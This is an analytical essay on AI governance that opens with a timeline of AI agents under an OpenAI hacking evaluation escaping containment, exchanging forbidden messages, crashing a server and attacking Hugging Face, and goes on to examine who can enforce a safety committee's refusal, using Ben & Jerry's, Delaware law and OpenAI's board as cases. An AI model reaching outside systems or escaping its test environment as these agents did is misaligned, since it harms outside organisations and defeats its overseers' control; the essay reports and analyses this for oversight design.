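In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Most of the dates below come from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring that drew largely on the company's disclosures. The date in late May comes from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

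| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw or decided | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents start exchanging messages that OpenAI had meant to prevent; a team notices that month but does not see the significance | 60 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the open internet; a team notices | 46 |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required" | 14 |
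| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs | 7 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations | 4 |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and says so publicly the next day | |

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop in time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company let the evaluation continue after the discovery in late May. It decided against stopping in late June, and in July it restarted the evaluations after a forced interruption. It has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Once the attack began, there was almost no time left. Metz and Stone report that the agents carried out much of the attack within 13 hours,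 and OpenAI took more than a week to realise that the agents were its own.

In OpenAI's defence, the signals look clearer in hindsight. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, which found that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Not For Private Gain quotes an employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Those earlier incidents may explain why nobody was alarmed, but they are also a warning, because repetition can make a danger seem acceptable. Before Challenger, damage to the shuttles' O-rings came to seem acceptable because earlier flights had returned safely with it.

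The advice of 27 June put the burden of proof where NASA had, on whoever wanted to stop. The evaluation was already running, so it would continue unless someone had a strong enough reason to halt it. Under the opposite rule, the first unexplained contact with the internet would have halted the evaluation until someone showed that the agents were contained. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, stock exchanges similarly suspend trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide in the middle of a panic.

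A veto over release would have made no difference, because nobody had proposed releasing the model mainly involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that only its own staff could use. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's safety committee had heard of the earlier signals, and Constantin adds that European rules may not cover a model of this kind. The company's technical protections were also concentrated at the later steps. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but they were not in use during the evaluation.

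The independent review left out the decisions of May and June. OpenAI commissioned it from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the period when stopping would have been easiest.

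Like OpenAI, Anthropic discovered breaches late, and only because it went back and looked for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI then stopped some of its training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after further incidents, including one in which an agent in training reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI said this second pause put it at a serious competitive disadvantage.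 It was unclear whether the pause was still in force when Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* covered the company's proposals of 30 November.

The pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop training at short notice and survive doing so, which companies might otherwise claim is impossible. They are weaker evidence about second deciders, because OpenAI announced the pauses as its own decisions and has not said that anyone outside management required them or had to agree before training resumed.

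Both pauses also came after something had gone wrong. In its safety framework, OpenAI had promised to have safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI labeled its Astra model "critical" for cyber capabilities before updating the framework, so the company was still working out the safeguards when it already needed them. OpenAI had said on 18 August that it would update the framework and slow training in the meantime.

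### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic announced two delays on 30 November 2026. One postponed the start of pretraining, the first main phase of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the decision, that staff had used the time to fix over 18,000 security issues, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. This delay comes early enough to reduce the risk of theft because the new model's weights do not exist yet.

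The other measure delays the use of new models to help build their successors. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), for 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use the model for research that would make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security research if they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei describes the measure as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

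In Anthropic's version, the power to delay the research belongs to the company's own management. The research can begin on day 15, whatever the checks have found, unless management decides otherwise. Under the proposed law, an agency that found something alarming could extend the wait. That would give a second decider a real say at a step that few safeguards cover.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that no outsider saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone judges when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the wait. The commentary accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. METR has been assessing Anthropic's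 models and safety practices since October, and could settle the question of dates if Anthropic let it publish what it saw.

Critics also think the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. This explanation is convincing, though the figures depend on one speculative forecast. The figures also measure only the delay to the whole field. A wait is also meant to give people time to examine a model before they rely on its work, and for that purpose it matters more whether two weeks is long enough to find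 a hidden flaw.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's announcement a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the situation to driving near a cliff in fog and says the driver should stop. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The three disagree mainly about how long it would take to make AI safe, a question no oversight arrangement can settle.

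### What waiting costs

Every delay also postpones a model's benefits, including new medicines and software that finds security flaws before criminals do. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much the checks achieve in that time. Suppose waiting a month loses a tenth of the gain from a release and lets engineers reduce the risk from 5 to 4 per cent. By management's figures, the wait gives up 0.2 in benefits and prevents 0.2 in expected harm (0.01 × 20), so management is indifferent. By the committee's figures, it gives up 0.1 and prevents 0.5, so the committee wants to wait. The committee should stop waiting once another month of work would reduce the risk by less than 0.2 of a percentage point. To justify a delay, it has to say what the engineers should do with the time.

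Rivals, especially in China, complicate this. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back releases, the gap would probably stay about the same, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. Limits on training or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

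If these estimates are right, waiting before release gives up the least of the lead, but it doesn't prevent harms from training and internal use. Preventing those harms requires delaying training or internal use, which gives up more of it. Delaying release is therefore easier for a company or government to promise, and a reader should check which kind of delay it has promised.

### Publishing the time to build and the time to check

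Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it takes to build a new system and how long it takes to check one. The developer would also say in advance what it will do when checking can no longer keep up with building. Publishing these times would not slow anyone down, and a company could start without waiting for its rivals or for a law.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build a model and 80 days to check it. It can finish checking each model before the next is ready. If AI then halves the build time, a new model is ready every 60 days. After 480 days the company has built eight models and a single team has checked six. A second team would clear the backlog, but the checks on each model would still finish 20 days after the next model was ready. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so a change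 of this size is plausible.

The numbers would show when a veto was about to become useless, which a list of approvals and refusals cannot do. But a company could make them look better by testing less, or by measuring the time spent on checking only from when the last preparations were complete. So each figure needs a fixed definition, a list of the tests it covers, and someone outside the company who can see the dates.

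## Checking enforcement: who can make a refusal hold and who can remove it

Suppose a committee knows the risk and refuses in time, but management releases the model anyway. To find out whether the refusal would hold, an investigator can ask who could go to court, which document they could rely on, what order they could get and how long it would take. The investigator should then ask what management or the investors would have to do to remove the committee.

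| Who might act | What they would rely on | What they could get | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee | A contract or charter that lets it refuse and lets it sue | An order to keep the promise | Days or weeks for a temporary order, often years for a judgment |
| Stockholders | The directors' legal duties | An order, or damages paid to the company | The same |
| A state attorney general | Charity law or consumer law | An order, or the removal of a charity's directors | The same |
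| A regulator | A statute | A ban, a fine or the loss of a licence | Often at once, without going to court first |
| People exposed to the risk | Usually nothing until the harm has happened | Damages | Years |

Suppose management defies half of the committee's timely refusals, and a court stops it in 30 per cent of those cases. Then 65 per cent of refusals hold (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), close to the 0.7 in the worked example. If the committee had no right to sue, only half would hold. A judgment two years later cannot undo irreversible harm, so the committee needs a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops an act until the court decides the case. An American court will usually grant one only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair.

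### The independent board of Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's provides the longest test of an enforceable veto held by independent directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the case in detail. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it became the only shareholder. It controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, but it agreed to an independent board to protect Ben & Jerry's progressive social mission. Nine of the eleven seats went to directors who chose their own successors, and nobody could remove one of these directors unless a majority of the nine asked for it. The board could block any licensing of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with the "essential integrity" of the brand. In the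 merger agreement, the companies also accepted that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's could get an injunction.

The board seems to have changed at least one decision. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to a complaint the board later filed in court, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected.

The arrangement broke down over sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Avi Zinger, a businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the settlements. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to those sales. Israeli law prevented Zinger from refusing to sell in the settlements while selling in Israel. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired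 at the end of 2022.

The directors lost control of their decision on the day of the announcement. They had wanted a statement that did not mention continued sales in Israel. The chief executive, to whom all the staff reported, had a line added to the website saying that the company would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement", and the directors could only complain to NBC News.

At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him everything he needed to run the business permanently in Israel and the territories, without the licence the board had tried to end. This included the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones.

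The directors sued on 5 July 2022, but the sale had already closed. In August a federal judge denied an injunction because the directors had not shown irreparable harm, even though the merger agreement said a breach would cause it. The two sides settled in December, and Zinger kept the business. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to its reasonable consent. In a later amendment, it agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on direct help for the farmers.

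This settlement led to a second lawsuit. Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its first rejection reasonable. The board sued in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking donations, failing to pay the almond farmers and suppressing the company's statements about Israel. Unilever denied the claims. In 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity connected to the board, saying the trustees had resisted an audit.

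### How the directors lost their seats

In December 2025 Unilever finished moving its ice cream brands into a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years of service, counting years already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 only the two directors appointed by the parent company were left.

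The former directors asked the court to let them challenge these changes. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the foundation won permission to join the suit, and that Magnum called its changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed major portions of the case against Unilever in August 2026. That was 21 months after the directors sued and about seven months after the last of them left.

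Neither parent company had to change the board's mind. Unilever controlled the website and the staff, and it could sign away the Israeli business. It funded the foundation and, according to the directors, stopped their pay during the first lawsuit. Magnum rewrote the rules on who could serve, and the directors said it also blocked a new member they had chosen. An investigator who reads only the clause about removing directors would miss all of this, and also needs to find out who controls the committee's budget, the staff who carry out its decisions, the assets it is supposed to protect and its membership rules.

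### Too much power or too little

Fried and Reiter think the directors had too much power. They use the term self-appointed mission guardians for people in this position, who can override investors and choose their own successors. Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to investors and do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A mission such as benefiting society is too vague for anyone to reward guardians for achieving it, and investors cannot dismiss them for causing harm. Guardians may therefore both hurt investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

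Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and then had to take him back. At Anthropic, a supermajority of stockholders can end the arrangement, and Fried and Reiter think this power moderates the guardians. Fried predicted in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that guardians would back off if investors strongly disliked a plan.

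The directors probably cost Unilever's investors a lot of money, but nobody can say how much. The company lost almost $10 billion in market value in the days around the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week and warned about rising costs. Fried and Reiter mention that its chief executive later left, but he had also failed to buy a large health business. The pension funds clearly sold because of the boycott, but New York's fund, for example, held only $111 million of stock in a company worth about $150 billion.

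The contrary reading is that the directors failed because their rights were too weak. In *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, van den Hoek (2025) argues that Ben & Jerry's could have negotiated better protection in 2000, and that founders who want to preserve a mission need to keep control. She found that the independent directors' control of the board had protected the mission much better than contractual promises had. She published this in spring 2025, before Magnum changed the bylaws. The board seats proved less secure than she thought, but their weakness supports her wider point that a mission is hard to protect after selling the company.

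Changing one right at a time helps to test the two readings. If the directors had been able to veto the transfer to Zinger, his licence would have expired and they would probably have got what they wanted. Unilever's investors would then have faced a longer boycott and probably larger losses. If Unilever had been able to dismiss the directors in July 2021, its investors would have avoided most of the trouble, and Zinger would have gone on selling ice cream. For both the mission and the investors to suffer, the directors had to be able to start the dispute but unable to win it. Weak rights therefore explain why the mission failed, and the lack of accountability explains why investors suffered.

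The directors may have misread their mission. Fried and Reiter point out that the founding documents called the mission "nonpartisan" and that Ben & Jerry's had sold ice cream in Israel for decades. If the directors were wrong, a stronger veto would only have helped them make a mistake. An AI safety committee could also be wrong, so there should be a way to correct a mistaken refusal, but that doesn't require letting investors dismiss the committee's members.

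### What an investor's power of removal does to a refusal

Fried and Reiter expect that investors with the power to remove guardians would use it only against those who behave unreasonably. They argue that if humanity were really at risk, a supermajority would not want to dismiss the people preventing the disaster, or would fear the public reaction.

In the worked example, however, the committee changes only the decisions on the 20 releases with a 5 per cent risk, and investors who share management's threshold of 10 per cent would consider it unreasonable whenever it refused one. Suppose the committee's members value their seats at 6, as the director did in the earlier example. If refusing brings more than a one in four chance of removal, their threshold rises above 5 per cent ((1 + 0.25 × 6) ÷ 50), and they approve all 20 without the investors having to remove anyone.

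Fried and Reiter accept part of this, writing that the power of removal makes guardians less able to pursue their mission and more likely to do too little. They think avoiding double trouble justifies this, but their paper is mainly about the risk to investors. People outside the company would want to know how large a supermajority the removal requires, how long it takes and whether the committee's existing refusals remain in force afterward. A six-month wait would not protect the members' seats, but it would give a refusal time to work and let the public see what the investors were trying to do.

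Some companies have long been under independent control, but their survival shows little about a committee that is supposed to turn down profitable releases. Supporters of such control could reply that it has lasted for generations without a crisis at Hershey, the chocolate company, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. A charitable trust has about 80 per cent of the votes in Hershey, and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk. The trust uses Hershey's profits to pay for a school, and the foundation pays for medical research and other causes in a similar way, so both want their company to make money, as investors do.

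### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Most of those people cannot enforce this duty. Under Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

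Only stockholders who meet the minimum stake in section 367 can sue over the balance. At a private company, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

The difference is enormous for a large company. When investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, 2 per cent of it was worth about $7.6 billion. Fried and Reiter estimate that each of the seven co-founders owned slightly less than 2 per cent, so even a founder would have needed another shareholder to join them to sue. If the company were listed, a small fund or a wealthy campaigner could buy enough shares to sue.

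A qualifying stockholder would still have trouble winning. Delaware law protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A court applying that standard would probably accept a profitable release with a disputed 5 per cent risk. The stockholders with the largest stakes also tend to gain the most from a release. OpenAI's foundation holds about 26 per cent of the company, which is more than enough to sue, but it would be suing directors it appointed and can remove.

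Nuclear law gives stronger rights to people exposed to a risk. Anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a hearing, and the commission generally presumes that people who live within 50 miles of a proposed reactor qualify. They can force the applicant to answer a well-supported objection, but they cannot veto the licence. Someone who fears an AI model has no similar right in Delaware, and it would be hard to use distance to decide who should have one.

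### Attorneys general and charities

A charity has no owners to sue its directors, so the state attorney general, an elected official in most states, represents the public's interest. The attorney general can ask a court to block a transaction, recover misused assets or remove the directors. Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee its foundation. They obtained written safety commitments before OpenAI restructured in 2025.

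This power can work quickly. In the summer of 2002, the trustees who controlled Hershey put the company up for sale. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them, a judge granted a preliminary injunction in early September, and the trustees gave up the sale about two weeks later. But the attorney general was running for governor and the sale threatened jobs in the town of Hershey, so he had political reasons to act that would not apply to every charity. It is also unclear whether stopping the sale left the school that the trust supports better off.

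Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general would enforce OpenAI's mission effectively, because the officials may lack "the will, the means or the political clout". The attorneys general can also relax an agreement. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask for changes to its 2025 commitments.

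An attorney general's authority over charities does not cover ordinary companies, but consumer law does. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled when Hindustan Times published *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

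If a court granted Florida's request, outside oversight would become compulsory at OpenAI before any law required it. But two months is a long time to wait for a decision about a training run. In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's September pause in training and said any policy should apply to the whole industry.

### Suits by Musk and by four nonprofits

Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI, and he now owns a competitor. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken OpenAI's founding agreement. He dropped that suit in June and filed a similar one in federal court in August. In March 2025, the judge refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, and the company completed it that October. Gioino reports that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026.

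The verdict came 21 months after Musk filed the second suit and seven months after the restructuring. Even if he had won, the court would have had to undo a change that investors already relied on. His defeat does not show that OpenAI kept to its mission, because a plaintiff can also lose by suing too late or by failing to prove an enforceable promise.

The broadest suit so far came from groups with no connection to the companies. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. Nagle, in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate injunction against building or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model. They also want the court to stop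 AI systems from directing AI research autonomously. They cite as evidence incidents in which agents allegedly escaped from tests and reached outside systems, including a government health database.

The suit's only claim is that the companies are violating California's Unfair Competition Law by creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health or comfort of a whole community. A private plaintiff can sue under this law only after losing money or property. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, which compiles other outlets' reports, says the nonprofits claim they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers. In 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled that diverting resources can meet this requirement, provided that the organisation did not spend them on the lawsuit itself. The nonprofits may therefore have standing where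 an ordinary resident would not.

The rest of the case looks harder. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) summarises the plaintiffs' argument that the companies have no realistic way to stop catastrophes that their own executives predict. A judge would have to treat a possible future disaster as a present nuisance, then freeze much of an industry based on disputed forecasts. Courts are usually reluctant to do either. But an injunction would have the advantage over a committee's refusal of binding five rivals at once, so none could argue that another of them would release the same thing.

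### When a president can dismiss the regulator

A regulator can usually enforce its own refusals, so it matters more who controls its members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term ran until 2029. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said Trump had dismissed him without cause. Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

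The Supreme Court settled the legal question in a case about a different agency. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The only reason given in their letters was that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her dismissal. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) reports that the court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

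The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the members of such agencies from being fired. Congress can now do so only for an agency that exercises no executive power. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that the decision affects two dozen or more agencies but exempts the Federal Reserve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues licences and enforces safety rules, so the ruling almost certainly applies to it.

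A commissioner who expects the president to dismiss her for a refusal will raise her threshold, just as the company director who feared for her seat did. The same would be true of the head of any new federal agency that could block AI models, like the one Amodei has proposed. If the president wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, he could replace the head before a disputed release, even if Congress had promised a fixed term.

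Chief Justice Roberts defended the ruling by arguing that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own". Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes his opinion and Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which argued that the Constitution lets Congress limit the reasons for dismissal. Roberts's argument resembles the case against guardians at a company, since a regulator nobody can dismiss may also misuse power, whereas voters can replace a president. But they may have to wait up to four years for an election, and a company can release a model in a day.

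Congress can still protect a refusal by writing more of it into law. If a statute banned the release of any model that had failed a named test, a new agency head could not lawfully approve one, whatever the president wanted. Congress could also give outsiders standing to challenge an approval in court. But tests for AI models become outdated quickly, and Congress is slow to change laws. The president does not appoint or dismiss state regulators, so he or she cannot reverse their refusals by replacing them, although Congress could override the states' rules by law.

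## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has tried two kinds of second decision-maker. Until 2025, its nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive of the whole organisation, as it did in November 2023. Since October 2025, a public benefit corporation has run the business, and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

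In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company that built ChatGPT. The nonprofit's six directors chose their own successors, and the company's investors, chiefly Microsoft, had no vote. On 17 November four of the six dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Nobody seriously disputed their legal power to do so.

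The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Toner gave some in an interview six months later. She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman did not tell them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied that ChatGPT was a research release built on a model that had been public for more than eight months. This is a reasonable response to the charge that the release was reckless, but it does not address the complaint that nobody told the board about it.

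Microsoft heard about the dismissal only minutes before the public did. On 20 November it announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest, and it offered jobs to colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. They were also loyal to Altman, and the board had told them little to change their minds. Even Sutskever signed. Within five days of his dismissal Altman had agreed to return, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

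The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not led to his dismissal. They found that the directors had the discretion to remove Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. They also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without warning important partners.

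### What the directors lacked in 2023

The board's strong point was its incentives. The three outside directors owned no shares in OpenAI, and they were willing to do something that management and the investors hated.

If Toner's account is right, the board lacked information. WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety matters less than it seems to, because a part-time board learns about safety mostly from the chief executive. Once the directors stopped believing him, they had no good way to judge whether any release was safe. They could have demanded their own staff or tests, which would have been milder than dismissing him and better suited to this problem.

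No release depended on the board's vote and the directors could choose the day, so timing did not defeat them. They voted when most of the staff were about to be paid for their shares.

Enforcement failed completely, although nobody went to court. The board controlled the company's legal structure, but not the employees, who could leave, or Microsoft, which could hire them. Ben & Jerry's directors similarly lost to an owner that controlled the staff and the website. Toner reportedly said during the crisis that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But Microsoft had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the same people would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit above them. If the board had held out, it might have lost its only influence over the research.

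The episode is weak evidence about risky releases because, according to the lawyers, the board was not trying to stop one. It does show that a formally absolute right to appoint and dismiss can last less than a week. A committee that asks for a month's delay provokes much less resistance than a board that removes a popular chief executive, so the committee's milder power may be easier to enforce.

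### The agreements with California and Delaware

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, resisted. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's review took over a year, and OpenAI changed its plan after pressure from both states. The California Attorney General and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware issued a statement of no objection with very similar conditions the next day.

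These are the clauses of the California memorandum that bear most directly on a risky decision.

| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | In safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' profits | Which matters count as safety and security |
| 9 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | The terms of the contract |
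| 10 | The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and see its papers | Whether the other members sit on both boards |
| 11 | The committee can demand safety measures or halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it | What happens if the company releases the model anyway |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director must serve on the nonprofit's board alone | Whether that director joins the committee |
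| 24 | The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes | Who would tell the attorney general that there was one |

Clause 8 is stricter than the balancing duty in ordinary Delaware law because it excludes stockholders' profit from the gain that helps set a director's approval threshold. The director can count only what they think a release does for the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity. But a director who believes humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead can count that as a large gain and end up with much the same threshold as before.

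The coalition Not For Private Gain fears, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), that a warrant held by the nonprofit gives it a reason to prefer speed. The warrant grants the nonprofit more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The restructuring valued the company at about $500 billion and the nonprofit's 26 per cent stake at about $130 billion, so the warrant would pay out once the company was worth very roughly $5 trillion. Clause 8 forbids directors to weigh that money when they judge a release, but outsiders could not tell if they did. The coalition therefore wanted the attorneys general to insist on written reasons, recorded at the time of each important decision.

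Clause 9 defines the approval right by what the committee did before the restructuring. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives the fullest public description of that practice. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release, and the committee, "along with the full board", can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. The wording leaves unclear whether the committee can order a delay by itself. Clause 11 suggests that it can, but the details are in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published.

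Delaware and California both made the nonprofit's control depend on its keeping a special class of shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up. Under clause 19, the board must notify California's attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. That would give the attorney general time to ask for an injunction.

### Two documents with opposite defaults

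Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main policy on catastrophic risk, management makes the final decision on a dangerous model, although a reader of the memorandum would expect the committee to make it. A group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model. The committee can look into the process and ask for reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

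The two documents differ most when the committee stays silent. Under the framework, the model is released unless the board intervenes, whereas a true approval right would block release until the committee agrees. In the worked example, switching to an approval right raised the number of decisions the committee changed from about four to about eight.

In practice, OpenAI seems to give the committee the final say on releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has referred in court to its "final review" of models, and InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the last word. But in a dispute, an executive who wanted to release a model could cite the written policy, which gives him the decision. Not For Private Gain observed in September 2026 that OpenAI had not revised the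 framework since April 2025, and that it therefore mentioned neither the new company nor the committee's power to demand safety measures. OpenAI had promised a revision the month before.

OpenAI also has a second, milder policy, the Frontier Governance Framework. It published this in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice, and breaking it can bring penalties under the California law. According to Not For Private Gain, the new policy omits the older framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. It also applies mostly to models that outsiders use, whereas the older framework covers internal use as well. The older framework's stricter promises therefore carry no penalty under the California law. The attorneys general could still bring a case if the company broke them, since the nonprofit has a duty to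 oversee safety, but it would be harder.

### What the committee has done

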